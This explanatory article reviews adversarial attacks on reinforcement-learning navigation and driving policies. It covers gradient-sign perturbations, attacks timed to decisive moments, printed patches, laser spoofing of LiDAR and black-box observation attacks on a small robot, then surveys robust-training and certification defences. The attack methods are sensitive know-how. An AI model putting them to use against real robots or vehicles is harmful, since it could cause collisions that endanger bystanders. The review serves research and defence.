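The 18 distances on the left have a weight of +0.1 and the 18 on the right have a weight of −0.1, so the robot turns towards the side with more room. If an attacker makes every reading on the left 0.05 metres too long and every reading on the right 0.05 metres too short, each false reading adds only 0.005 radians per second to the turning rate. But all 36 change the rate in the same direction, so together they add 36 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.18 radians per second, or about 10 degrees per second.

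Random errors of the same size mostly cancel. If each reading were 5 centimetres too long or too short at random, the turning rate would typically be off by about 0.03 radians per second, a sixth as much. When all readings have equal weight, coordinated changes to n readings have about √n times the effect of random ones. For a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels, that factor is 84.

The fast gradient sign method applies the same idea to neural networks. A network has no fixed weight for each reading. It does have a gradient, which describes how strongly, and in which direction, the output responds to a small change in each input value. The attacker computes the gradient of a measure of harm, such as how far the policy moves away from its preferred action, and uses only the signs:

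change = ε × sign(gradient)

Here ε is the largest change the attacker allows to any single value. The method treats the network as linear around the current input and moves every value up or down by ε, whichever does more harm. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) explains that this approximation often works because deep networks tend to be linear over surprisingly large ranges of input.

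Robots use inputs like those in the example. The policy in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) receives 36 LiDAR values and a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels. That paper's attack uses a backdoor triggered by a printed patch. The fast gradient sign method doesn't require planting a backdoor first, so it works on an ordinary policy.

### What the next readings do to the error

At 1 metre per second, a robot that kept turning an extra 10 degrees per second would be about 0.8 metres off its line after three seconds. In a straight corridor, however, the steering rule would prevent this. The false readings look like those of a robot 5 centimetres too far to the right. Once the robot has moved about 5 centimetres to the left, the true distances have changed enough to cancel the false shift, and the extra turning stops. If the robot also straightens up promptly, it continues down the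 corridor slightly off centre.

In other places, the same feedback enlarges the error. Suppose a pillar stands directly ahead, with equal room on both sides. After a small push to the left, each step that way opens up more room, so the rule turns the robot further left without further help from the attacker. If the left side leads into a different aisle, the robot's route changes.

The harm therefore depends heavily on where the robot is when the false readings arrive. The earliest attacks ignored this and changed every reading.

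### Atari policies and attacks that transfer

Huang and colleagues attacked policies for the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each policy received the last four screen images, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1. They trained the policies with DQN, A3C and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), a forerunner of PPO. For each game and training method, they attacked up to three of the best policies and averaged the scores over ten playthroughs.

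In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 cut the score by half or more. The smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, so saving the altered image in that format would erase the change. An attacker would need access to the numbers inside the program to make a change this small. Huang and colleagues did even more damage with the same total change by altering a few pixels by large amounts. In Pong, the best change of this kind was a fake ball below the real one, which is closer to what someone could do by placing an object in front of a camera.

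The video game experiments also included attackers who could not see the target policy. These attackers trained a substitute policy in the same game, computed input changes against the substitute, and applied them to the target. The attacks were less effective than white-box attacks, and even less effective when the substitute came from a different training method, but they still lowered scores significantly in most games. Keeping a robot's network parameters secret is therefore only partial protection if an attacker can train in a similar simulator.

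*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) shows the comparison with random noise more clearly. The target was an A3C policy that played Pong from images of 42 by 42 pixels. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected it. Noise had to reach about 0.05 to do severe damage, but gradient-based changes of 0.001 were enough. The linear rule predicts a large gap because each image gave the attacker 1,764 values to coordinate.

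Kos and Song then reduced the number of attacked images. Changing every tenth image, about 125 per game, did little harm. Changing about 120 images only when the policy's value estimate was high, meaning that it was close to scoring, was far more effective. They also tried computing a new change every tenth image and reusing it in between. This worked as well as computing a new change for every image, so an attacker with a slow computer could keep up with a fast policy.

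### Decisive moments and chosen destinations

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed a more general rule for when to attack. For each state, they computed the gap between the policy's most and least likely actions:

c(s) = max π(a|s) − min π(a|s)

The attacker changes the image only when the gap between the policy's highest and lowest action probabilities exceeds a threshold, and tries to make the policy choose its least likely action. If "left" has the highest probability, 0.95, and "right" has the lowest, 0.01, the gap is 0.94 and a wrong move would probably hurt the agent's performance. When all actions are about equally likely, the gap is near zero and the choice hardly matters. For DQN policies, Lin and colleagues first converted the Q-values into probabilities.

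Bai and colleagues had instead looked for near-ties between Q-values, which are easy to flip, though flipping them often does no harm. An attacker who changes thousands of pixels at once can overturn even a strong preference, and so can choose the moments when this does the most harm. Across five Atari games, Lin and colleagues lowered the score as much by attacking 25% of the steps, on average, as by attacking every step.

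Their second method lures the policy to a state that the attacker has chosen:

1. A video prediction network estimates what the screen will show after a given series of actions.
2. A planner tries 2,000 random series, keeps the 400 that end closest to the target image, and draws new series resembling those. It repeats this several times.
3. The attacker alters the current image so that the policy takes the first action of the best series.
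4. After that one action, the attacker plans again from the new state.

Lin and colleagues chose each target by playing random actions and recording the state the game reached, so every target was reachable. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the method succeeded in more than 70% of attempts in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video predictions were less accurate.

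A robot can easily correct a wrong move on most of its route, but mistakes matter more at junctions, doorways and kerbs. An attacker who altered the camera images only there might do nearly as much harm as one who altered all of them, and would leave less evidence. However, the attacker must know how the policy ranks possible actions, either from its parameters or from a good substitute model.

Luring is more limited. If a robot makes ten decisions per second and moves at 1 metre per second, 40 steps take it 4 metres. That might be enough to send it through the wrong door or off a kerb, but not to another address. To divert it further, the attacker would have to lure it repeatedly while its policy kept steering back towards the real goal. The attacker would also need to predict what the camera will see on a crowded street, where people's movements are at least as hard to predict as those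 of the enemies in Seaquest.

### Steering is harder to upset than button presses

An Atari policy chooses between a few buttons, so a small change in its output can switch it from "up" to "down". Most wheeled robots receive a speed and a turning rate, which can change gradually. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes a policy more tolerant of attacks, because a nearby action can often make up for the one the attacker disturbed. There may also be several good routes to the goal.

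Duan and colleagues searched for the changes to sensor readings that most reduce the overlap between the policy's whole range of likely actions before and after the change. Earlier attacks compute the gradient from a single action drawn from the policy. Duan and colleagues tested their attack on simulated cars that received LiDAR and motion-sensor readings and had learned with TRPO to reach a goal, drive in a circle or press buttons while avoiding hazards.

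| Task | Reward without attack | Fast gradient sign method | Attack on the whole range of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 26.0 | 23.1 (−11%) | 20.0 (−23%) |
| Drive in a circle | 42.1 | 40.9 (−3%) | 33.5 (−21%) |
| Press buttons | 9.1 | 7.5 (−18%) | 5.4 (−41%) |

These averages come from 1,000 trips in three independent experiments. Even the stronger attack, with 100 rounds of calculation per step, left most of the reward intact. Duan and colleagues compared it with seven earlier attacks but not with random noise, and they measured only reward.

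### A printed patch in front of a toy robot

An outside attacker has to feed false input to a robot through its real camera. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) tried this with a printed picture in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They believed it was the first adversarial attack on a physical robot controlled by deep reinforcement learning.

The target was an Anki Vector, a small toy robot with a camera. It had learned with DQN to move around a closed playground by going forward, turning left or turning right. In training, it received a reward of 3 for moving forward and −10 for a collision. Pan and colleagues tested a white-box attacker and a black-box attacker. The black-box attacker can run the policy and see its outputs but not its parameters, which they compare to a product that ships with a working copy of the policy.

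An attacker without the parameters has to estimate the gradient. To do this for one pixel, the attacker raises and lowers its value slightly and compares the outputs. An image of 84 by 84 pixels takes 14,112 queries, two for each pixel. Pan and colleagues cut the number to between about 1,200 and 6,100 by starting with random pixels and then testing only the neighbours of those that mattered.

A printed picture also has to work when the colours are slightly off or the robot sees it from an unexpected angle, so the researchers optimised it over many random positions, rotations, and levels of brightness and contrast. They then mounted a piece of the printout at five positions around the robot's view and turned the robot to 50 angles, up to 60 degrees to either side. An attack counted as successful if the policy chose the bad action the attacker had picked.

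With the patch directly in front, the attack success rate was 55% for the white-box attacker and 50% for the black-box attacker. With the patch to the left, the rates fell to 33% and 29%. The small difference between the two attackers suggests that hiding the policy's parameters gives little protection if an attacker can query it.

The rates are difficult to interpret. A policy that chose among its three actions at random would pick the attacker's action a third of the time, and the lowest rates are no higher than that. A trained policy should choose a bad action much less often, but Pan and colleagues report no test without the patch or with an ordinary picture in its place. The best action may also change as the robot turns away from the patch, so the attacker's choice could be right from some angles. Finally, the rates are for single views, and a robot that chooses badly in half of them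 might still recover before it hits a wall.

Pan and colleagues' driving simulations had better experimental controls. In the racing simulator TORCS, a car with a DQN policy collected a reward of 571 without an attack, 582 with one fixed pattern of random noise, and about 9 with a gradient-based pattern that the attacker computed from the first ten images and then reused. Two further tests, in which the attacker selected a fifth of the first 60 images, confirmed that some moments matter more than others. The reward fell to 30 when the attacker based the patterns on the images for which the Q-values varied most, but only to 303 when the attacker used those with the least variation.

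In simulation, Abdullah Hosseini and Junaid Qadir attacked a PPO policy that follows a lane using camera images. They altered the images and tampered with the reward while the policy was still learning, so their attacker needs access to the training process. Compared with ordinary training, training on altered images left the car driving in circles, and training on false rewards made it drive against the direction of the road. The study is described by Duckietown, a platform for teaching and research with miniature self-driving cars. Duckietown's account gives no scores or number of runs, and the researchers left tests on a real Duckiebot to future work.

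### Driving a ROSMASTER R2 off its track

The strongest evidence from a moving robot comes from Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*. They trained a policy directly on a ROSMASTER R2, a small wheeled robot, to drive it along an indoor track. The training method, PPO-Lagrangian, adds a penalty for unsafe steps to PPO and adjusts the penalty's weight to keep violations within a budget. In this case, the budget allowed the robot to exceed 0.36 metres per second on 5% of steps.

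A separate network compresses each camera image into 128 numbers. The policy receives these numbers instead of the image, along with the robot's speed and turning rate, and outputs throttle and steering.

The attacker has no access to the policy's parameters and sends it no test queries. Instead, the attacker learns three models from recordings of safe driving and from practice in a matching environment. One is a substitute policy. Another predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. The third scores how much an observation differs from those in the safe recordings. At each step, the attacker uses them together:

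1. Add a trial change to the 130 numbers and compute the substitute policy's action.
2. Predict the observation that would follow this action.
3. Score the prediction, and adjust each number in the direction that raises the score, within a limit of 0.1.
4. Repeat the adjustment, then pass the altered numbers to the real policy.

Each test run was 300 steps long and began at a fixed starting point. If the robot left the track, an operator recorded it and the run ended. The cost in the table is the share of the 300 steps on which the robot drove or turned too fast, plus those it never drove because it had left the track.

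| Change to the observation | What the attacker uses | Segments | Left the track | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 20 | 0 | 9.0% |
| Random, same limit | Nothing | 5 | 0 | 8.0% |
| Largest change in the substitute's action | Substitute policy | 10 | 4 | 34.7% |
| Largest change in the substitute's action probabilities | Substitute policy | 15 | 6 | 30.8% |
| Highest predicted difference from safe driving | All three learned models | 19 | 17 | 65.2% |
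| Same aim, with the real policy's gradients | Learned models and policy parameters | 5 | 5 | 81.9% |

The random changes are the most important comparison because they show that not every disturbance of this size disrupts the robot's driving. Five segments is a small sample, but a second test, which doubled the limit and used the real policy's gradients, supports the result. The robot left the track in all nine segments of that test, and never did so under random changes of the same size.

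Under the main attack, the robot lasted a median of 93 out of 300 steps. A robot that leaves the track at that point misses the other 207 steps (69%), so most of the harm came from leaving the track rather than from speeding. The tests covered one policy on one track, in four sessions over two days. The researchers did not alternate attacked and normal runs, although each session ended with normal ones.

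Simulations in the same paper show why reward alone is a poor measure of harm. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, the strongest attack raised the average number of speeding steps per trip from 0.01 to 11.93, while the reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. An evaluation like Duan and colleagues', which recorded only reward, would have missed most of this. Across five simulated tasks with three limits each, the attack did more harm than random changes in 12 of 15 cases.

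For these simulations, Fan and colleagues used only 20 recorded trips per policy, or 6,000 steps in most tasks. At ten steps per second, that would be ten minutes of driving. Recordings of a different safe policy for the same task worked about as well as recordings of the target policy. Companies that publish driving data may therefore help attackers as well as researchers. The 30 minutes of fleet recordings that Robot.com has made public would be enough by this count, but a busy street is far more varied than a simulated track. The attacker would also still need a matching environment to practise in.

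### What access to the encoded image implies

This attacker needs more access than the term "black-box" suggests. It doesn't need to know the policy's parameters, but it has to read and rewrite 130 numbers inside the robot's software at every step. Fan and colleagues describe this access as a compromised perception pipeline, and they did not try to fool the camera. On their robot, a workstation ran both the policy and the attack.

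Someone with that much access usually has simpler options, so the attack makes sense mainly if the attacker controls one component, such as a supplier's image-processing package, but not the motors. It could also be harder to trace, because the logs would record each command as the policy's output.

Placing an object in the room requires much less access but gives the attacker less control. A poster changes many of the 128 numbers at once, in ways that depend on distance, angle and light, and there may be no real scene that produces exactly the numbers the attack needs. The ROSMASTER result therefore does not show that a printed patch could drive the same robot off its track. Pan's patch did pass through a real camera, but Pan and colleagues did not test it over a complete drive or show that it made a robot crash.

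Attacks on policies that follow spoken or written instructions raise the same problem. For example, an attacker could try to alter either the camera image or the written instruction given to Mistral AI's navigation model. Fan and colleagues list visual inputs and tasks with language instructions among their topics for future work.

### False distances from a laser beside the route

An attacker can falsify LiDAR readings from outside the robot. The sensor sends out laser pulses and times their return, so another laser can send false pulses that look like reflections. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) used such pulses to corrupt a robot's estimate of its own position. The attacker places one laser device beside the route and knows the route and the type of LiDAR, but has no access to the robot's software or data.

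The targets were three programs for simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which build a map while working out where the sensor is on it. None was a learned policy. They line up each new scan with earlier ones to infer how far the sensor has moved, and ignore pairs of points that are too far apart to match. Earlier attacks inserted a fake curved wall at a fixed distance. These attacks rarely worked in places with many real features, because those features outweighed the fake wall.

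Nagata and colleagues changed the attack in two ways. They inserted a flat or right-angled wall, whose points all push the estimate in a consistent direction, and moved it towards and away from the sensor. The attack did the most harm when the wall moved almost as far between scans as the matching limit allowed. Halving that limit from 1 metre to 0.5 metres also halved the most harmful wall speed, from 9.8 to 4.9 metres per second.

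They simulated the attack from 100 places along each of three recorded courses and counted a position error of at least 3 metres as a success. The moving wall succeeded in 87.2% of trials on average, compared with 22.8% for the fixed one. Indoors, with a real laser aimed at a LiDAR and motion sensor on a test rig, the success rate was close to 100% for all three programs. That figure comes from running each program 100 times on the recorded data with different random settings, not from 100 separate laser attacks. No robot drove using the false position.

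A false position misleads both A* and a learned policy that receives its position as an input. Nagata and colleagues therefore demonstrated a weakness in localisation that may also affect learned policies, rather than a weakness of learning.

The same equipment could in principle also mislead a policy that steers by LiDAR distances. According to Nagata and colleagues, earlier work showed that a laser can replace nearly all the points in an 80-degree span of a LiDAR's view. In the 36-beam example, that span covers eight readings. If all eight are on the left and each becomes 2 metres too long, the rule turns the robot by an extra 8 × 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 radians per second, almost nine times as much as the 5-centimetre changes did. However, a runtime check can detect 2-metre errors much more easily than 5-centimetre ones, and a LiDAR that varies the timing of its pulses is much harder to fool.

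### A worse reading need not cause a crash

Many attack studies measure only how an attack changes the system's output, without letting the vehicle drive. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested how well such results predict what happens on the road. They disturbed the live sensor data of a full-size Volkswagen Passat as it drove past parked cars on a public street at 20 kilometres per hour.

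One of the two driving systems was a neural network that had learned to steer from recordings of human driving. The other was a conventional system that grouped LiDAR points into obstacles and planned a path around them. Neither was trained by reinforcement learning. The disturbances were ordinary ones, such as rain, blur, noise and missing points, and the researchers had not optimised them to cause harm. The study is still relevant to learned navigation because it measured the effects of the same disturbances on recorded data and on a moving vehicle.

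The offline test of the LiDAR system measured the share of normally detected objects that the system still found. One method of thinning out the points reduced this share to 74% on average, yet the car completed the route at the highest severity. Impulse noise, which adds isolated false values, left the share at 96%, but the car failed at all three severities, twice by collision. Across all the disturbances tested on the road, the loss of detections correlated only moderately with the failure rate (0.40, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

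The correlation between steering error and failure rate was somewhat higher for the camera system, at 0.56, but none of the five worst cases by steering error was among the five worst on the road. These results come from one car on one short street, and the researchers drove most combinations only once. They still show that the offline ranking can be badly wrong in both directions.

Timing probably explains much of the mismatch. Lambertenghi and colleagues observed that nearby vehicles sometimes disappeared from the detections for a few scans. In completed runs, the system still detected at least 94% of vehicles within 5 metres, so these gaps barely show in an average over the whole drive. At 20 kilometres per hour, the car covers 2.8 metres in half a second, so missing a parked car for that long at the wrong moment may be enough to cause a collision.

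## Training policies to withstand false readings, from 2018

The most direct defence against false readings is to train the policy on them, which Pattanaik and colleagues tried in 2018. Later tests were discouraging. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested this defence on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. Without any attack, Hopper earned a reward of 3,168 after ordinary training, 174 after training with false readings in half of the steps, and 6 after training with them in every step.

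A 2021 version kept most of the ordinary reward, but the strongest attack cut its reward to 291, while a policy with no defence still earned 636. Researchers therefore needed a clearer idea of what they were training for.

### The true state and the false one

Zhang and Chen's group gave the problem a precise form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard description of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The new version puts an adversary, written ν, between the world and the policy:

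1. The world is in a true state s.
2. The adversary picks a false state ν(s) from a set B(s) of permitted ones.
3. The policy receives ν(s) and chooses its action.
4. The action takes effect in the true state, and the world moves on from there.

False readings change a robot's observations without changing its surroundings. If a car's satellite position is two metres off, for example, the wall beside it has not moved. The set B(s) contains the observations that the adversary can give the policy when the true state is s. In the experiments, the adversary could change each number in the observation by at most ε. For the robot with 36 LiDAR distances and an ε of 5 centimetres, B(s) contains every scan whose distances are all within 5 centimetres of the true ones.

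Training should then solve

max over π [ min over ν E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ) ]

where E is the average over chance events. The adversary looks for the false readings that hurt a given policy most, and training looks for the policy with the best worst case. As Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, points out, the inner part of the formula is the attacker's problem and the outer part is the defender's.

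### Why the highest ordinary reward is not enough

Ordinary training includes no adversary, so it doesn't reward a policy for keeping a margin for error. Suppose one policy drives a delivery robot 10 centimetres from the kerb and another keeps it a metre away. With correct readings, both robots arrive on time and earn the same reward, but a position error of 20 centimetres can put the first robot in the road and not the second. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with two paths home, one of which passes close to a bomb.

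The best policy without an attack can be the worst one under attack. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a world of three states and two actions. One action earns a reward of 1 in state 1 and nothing in states 2 and 3, and the other does the reverse. At a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that always chooses the rewarded action has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If an adversary reports state 1 as state 2, and states 2 and 3 as state 1, this policy chooses wrongly every time and its value drops to 0. A policy that chooses by coin toss ignores its readings, so its value stays at 50 whatever the adversary reports.

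No policy in this world is best in every state. Always taking the first action has a value of 100 in states 2 and 3 but 0 in state 1, while the coin toss has a value of 50 in all three, so choosing between them requires deciding which states matter more. The example is extreme because the adversary may report any state as any other, far more than a 5-centimetre error allows.

### Penalising changes of action

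If a small error in the readings barely changes the robot's action, it should do little harm. The 2020 paper proves that an adversary can reduce the policy's value by at most a constant times the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities within B(s). The constant is 2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, that comes to about 19,800, although the value itself can never exceed 100. The bound is a good reason to keep the shift small, but it is rarely usable as a guarantee, because in this example it is informative only if no permitted reading shifts the probabilities by more than about half a percentage point.

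The training method adds a penalty to the usual procedure:

1. Let the policy act, and record the states it visits.
2. For each state, search B(s) for the reading that changes the action most.
3. Multiply that change by a weight κ and add it to the quantity that training minimises.
4. Update the network and start again.

For continuous commands such as steering, the penalty grows with the square of the change in the average command. For a Q-network, it pushes the best action's Q-value well above the others.

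This can reduce performance. For the robot with 36 LiDAR distances, halving every weight in the steering rule halves the effect of false readings, but it also makes the robot turn half as hard away from a real wall.

In practice, the penalty's effect on ordinary reward depends heavily on the task. It left the reward of a simulated two-legged walker unchanged and nearly halved that of HalfCheetah, a running robot. It raised the reward of a simulated humanoid from 5,271 to 6,624. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps with robots that are hard to train, such as the humanoid, which has 376 input values. Raising κ too far can reduce the ordinary reward, which fell to 1,436 on Hopper at the highest setting tested.

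### Training against a learned adversary

A policy that reacts smoothly can still follow a dangerous route. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed this without a neural network. They computed an exact policy for a small grid with traps and let an adversary shift the robot's reported position by one cell. The robot repeatedly ran into a trap.

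Finding the worst false readings is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The adversary treats the policy as part of the world, chooses a false reading as its action, and earns whatever the policy loses. It doesn't need the policy's parameters. Training alternates between the two sides:

1. Freeze the policy, and train the adversary to lower its reward with changes of at most ε.
2. Freeze the adversary, and train the policy on the false readings that it produces.
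3. Repeat, so that each side keeps adapting to the other.

Memory helps the policy, probably by letting it compare a reading with earlier ones and with its own movements. On the small grid, a policy with eight memory states almost cancelled the attack's effect. For the larger tasks, the 2021 study used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries information from one step to the next. Memory alone did not reliably protect the policy, since an LSTM with ordinary training did about as badly under attack as a network without memory.

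The table compares the methods on four simulated robots. Each cell gives the reward without an attack, then the lowest average reward under any of six kinds of attack.

| Simulated robot | Ordinary training | Penalty on action changes | Learned adversary and LSTM | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
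| Ant (four legs) | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

A negative reward means that the attack made the robot move backwards. The combined method did best under attack on all four robots. Without an attack, its reward was 4% higher than after ordinary training for Hopper and 6% to 14% lower for the other three robots, a modest loss for the added protection. For each method, the researchers trained 21 policies and reported the one with median robustness, so that a lucky run would not distort the results.

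These robots only had to move forward, with no destination and nothing to avoid. The figures therefore show that the methods work on moving robots, but they do not measure the safety of a route.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Training an adversary roughly doubles the computation and the amount of practice, according to Liang and colleagues. Their method, worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR), estimates what the worst attack would cost without carrying one out. It works in four steps:

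1. For each recorded state, calculate which actions the policy could choose if its reading were anywhere in B(s).
2. Train a second value network that assumes the policy will always take the worst of those actions.
3. Update the policy to raise both its ordinary value and this worst-case value.
4. Penalise changes of action, most heavily in states where a wrong action costs most.

The second network learns from an equation much like that of Q-learning:

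worst-case Q(s, a) = r + γ × min worst-case Q(s′, a′)

The minimum covers only the actions a′ that false readings could cause. Suppose the reward is −1, γ is 0.9, and the next state offers one action worth 8 and another worth 3. Ordinary Q-learning uses the value of the better action, so its estimate is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. If a permitted false reading could cause the worse action, the worst-case estimate is −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7. Otherwise, it stays at 6.2. The policy therefore learns to avoid places where a small error would greatly reduce the reward, such as the edge of the kerb.

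Step 4 measures a state's importance by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values. Lin and colleagues used a similar gap to choose when to attack, so the defence concentrates on the moments a good attacker would pick.

On the Atari game Bank Heist, WocaR scored 1,220 without an attack, 7% less than a policy with ordinary training. Under the strongest attack, it scored 754, while the ordinary policy scored 102. On Pong, it scored the maximum of 21. Training took about 18 hours, compared with 35 for the plain penalty on action changes. For the walking and running robots, Liang and colleagues describe WocaR's reward without an attack as competitive with that of other robust methods.

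On the two-legged walker, WocaR earned 20% more reward under the strongest attack than a newer form of training against a learned adversary, after about half as much practice. The walker trained against the adversary learned to hop on one leg, perhaps because it had adapted to that particular adversary. The WocaR walker instead lowered its body, which should help against almost any disturbance.

### Choosing the action with the best guaranteed value

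*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) changes how the robot uses its Q-values to choose actions, without changing how the network is trained. The method assumes that the true state is within ε of the robot's reading. For each action, the robot calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the network's Q-value across all states in that range, then takes the action with the highest bound.

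Suppose "left" has an estimated value of 0.80 and a guaranteed minimum of 0.30, while "right" has 0.70 and 0.60. A robot using an ordinary Q-network turns left, but one using the certified rule turns right, because "left" might be worth as little as 0.30, perhaps if a pedestrian is slightly closer than the sensors indicate. Turning right is worth 0.10 less than turning left if the reading is correct, but at least 0.30 more if "left" is actually worth only 0.30.

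Checking every possible state one by one is impossible, so the method encloses the network between simpler functions. Each unit in the network passes on a positive input and turns a negative one into zero. If the range of readings keeps a unit's input on one side of zero, the unit is linear. Otherwise, the method encloses it between two straight lines. Working through all the layers gives every input i an effective weight Aᵢ, and the guaranteed minimum is

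(linear lower bound at the received reading) − (ε₁|A₁| + ε₂|A₂| + …)

The second bracket adds up the worst effects of all the errors, as in the steering example. Each input can have its own limit εᵢ, so a robot can allow for large errors in a pedestrian's position and none in its own speed. The straight lines make the bound pessimistic. The real minimum for "left" might be 0.65, in which case the robot would turn right unnecessarily.

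Lütjens and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation with one robot and one moving agent that stood in for a pedestrian. The robot moved at 1 metre per second and chose among 11 headings up to 30 degrees to either side. Its reward was 1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for a collision. An attack or random noise shifted the pedestrian's apparent position. Each result is an average over 500 runs.

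Collisions rose drastically for the undefended robot as the false shifts grew. The defence reduced collisions further as the robot allowed for larger errors, and it helped most under the strongest attack, a shift of 0.23 metres. The paper plots the collision counts but does not list them. In one illustrated run, with noise of up to 0.4 metres, the undefended robot hit the pedestrian and the defended one reached its goal. Choosing an action took about 20 milliseconds, fast enough for a moving robot.

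Without an attack, the defence reduced the reward only slightly at moderate settings. Once ε exceeded about 0.1, the reward dropped sharply because the robot ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. If ε was in metres, like the attack, the most useful settings were too small to cover a shift of 0.23 metres. The robot did better under that attack with the defence, but the certificate did not guarantee this improvement.

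For a single decision, the certificate guarantees that the network's Q-value for the chosen action is at least the stated minimum for every true state within ε of the reading. It does not show that the Q-value is right, and the paper assumes a perfectly learned Q-function. It also does not cover errors larger than ε or later steps. Liang and colleagues stress that later steps matter because an action that looks safe now can lead to a place where the next false reading does great harm. The rule also needs a short list of actions to compare, so it does not work directly for a robot that steers continuously.

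A different certificate guarantees that the policy's action stays the same for every permitted reading. Zhang and colleagues certified every action in Pong, and therefore the final score, for image changes of up to 1/255. In the more complicated game Road Runner, they certified 47.5% of actions. They write that certifying the reward is infeasible for most tasks because the environment's dynamics are too complex. For a delivery robot, a certified reward would have to account for how pedestrians respond to the robot.

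### A left turn across oncoming traffic

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, October 2025) applied training against an adversary to a task closer to navigation. A simulated car turns left across oncoming traffic without a traffic light to protect it. The car receives its own speed and heading and the relative positions and speeds of up to six nearby vehicles, and it controls only its acceleration.

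Earlier learned adversaries gained whatever reward the policy lost, which made the game zero-sum. A car's reward includes speed as well as safety, so such an adversary may merely slow the car down. In this method, the adversary is rewarded only when the car crashes, so the two rewards no longer add up to zero and the game is general-sum. The adversary plans over many steps. At each step, it chooses a target acceleration for the car, then computes a false reading that brings the policy's output as close to that target as possible.

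The car trains against this adversary under two constraints. When its readings are correct, it must avoid actions that the adversary's value network rates as likely to cause a crash. When its readings are false, its actions must stay close to those it would take with correct ones, a constraint similar to the penalty on action changes.

The researchers compared their method with six others over 200 test drives per setting. PPO, SAC and TD3 are standard training methods. SAC-Lag and FNI add safety objectives to training but no attacks, and DARRL trains against an adversary that plans only one step ahead.

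| Method | Success, no attack | Success, ε = 0.01 | Success, ε = 0.03 | Success, ε = 0.05 | Collisions, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 41.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| SAC | 100% | 99.2% | 35.4% | 6.5% | 93.5% |
| TD3 | 74.4% | 57.0% | 3.4% | 5.3% | 76.5% |
| SAC-Lag | 100% | 98.5% | 16.8% | 4.8% | 92.3% |
| FNI | 100% | 90.4% | 50.3% | 7.0% | 93.0% |
| DARRL | 98.5% | 97.4% | 57.3% | 68.2% | 31.8% |
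| General-sum method | 100% | 96.0% | 74.5% | 87.2% | 12.8% |

The paper's headline claim is a success rate at least 27.9% higher than that of earlier methods. This is a relative gain under the strongest attack, where success rose by 19 percentage points. Under the weakest attack, SAC, SAC-Lag and DARRL all did slightly better than the paper's method. Without an attack, the car completed every turn and averaged 12.57 metres per second, only about 4% slower than with the fastest method.

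In the table, both DARRL and the general-sum method did better at 0.05 than at 0.03, which is suspicious because an attacker allowed changes of up to 0.05 can always use a change of 0.03. Unless the researchers trained a separate policy for each limit, their adversary missed stronger attacks at 0.05, and the 87.2% is too high. A collision in one turn out of eight would be unacceptable on a real street.

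TD3's result suggests that smooth reactions are not enough to withstand attack. TD3 was the steadiest of the six comparison methods in a separate test of how much small changes to a reading alter the action, but it completed only about one turn in twenty against an adversary that planned ahead.

The car existed only in a traffic simulator, and Zhang, Liang, Lütjens and their colleagues also ran their experiments in simulations or video games. The navigation policies in *NavRL++* were trained with sensor errors and then run on real robots, but those errors were not attacks. The ROSMASTER R2 faced a deliberate attack on hardware, but its training, like SAC-Lag's, covered safety without false readings. No result from a physical robot yet shows how much robust training would have helped it.

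### Attacks that the defenders did not choose

Researchers who publish a defence usually also choose the attacks and the value of ε, so a good result may mean only that the attack was weak. In 2021, for example, Zhang and colleagues used their new learned adversary to attack policies they had trained with their own penalty method. The lowest reward under any older attack had been 3,412 for the four-legged robot and 3,668 for the two-legged walker. Under the new attack, the rewards fell to 2,511 and 2,908. The defence still helped a great deal in both cases, but the earlier figures had overstated its benefit.

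The effect is even clearer in Bank Heist, where Liang and colleagues tested the penalty method with image changes of up to 3/255. A standard gradient attack left a score of 1,176 out of 1,245, while a learned attack with the same limit left only 489. Someone who tested only the gradient attack would have concluded that the policy was almost immune.

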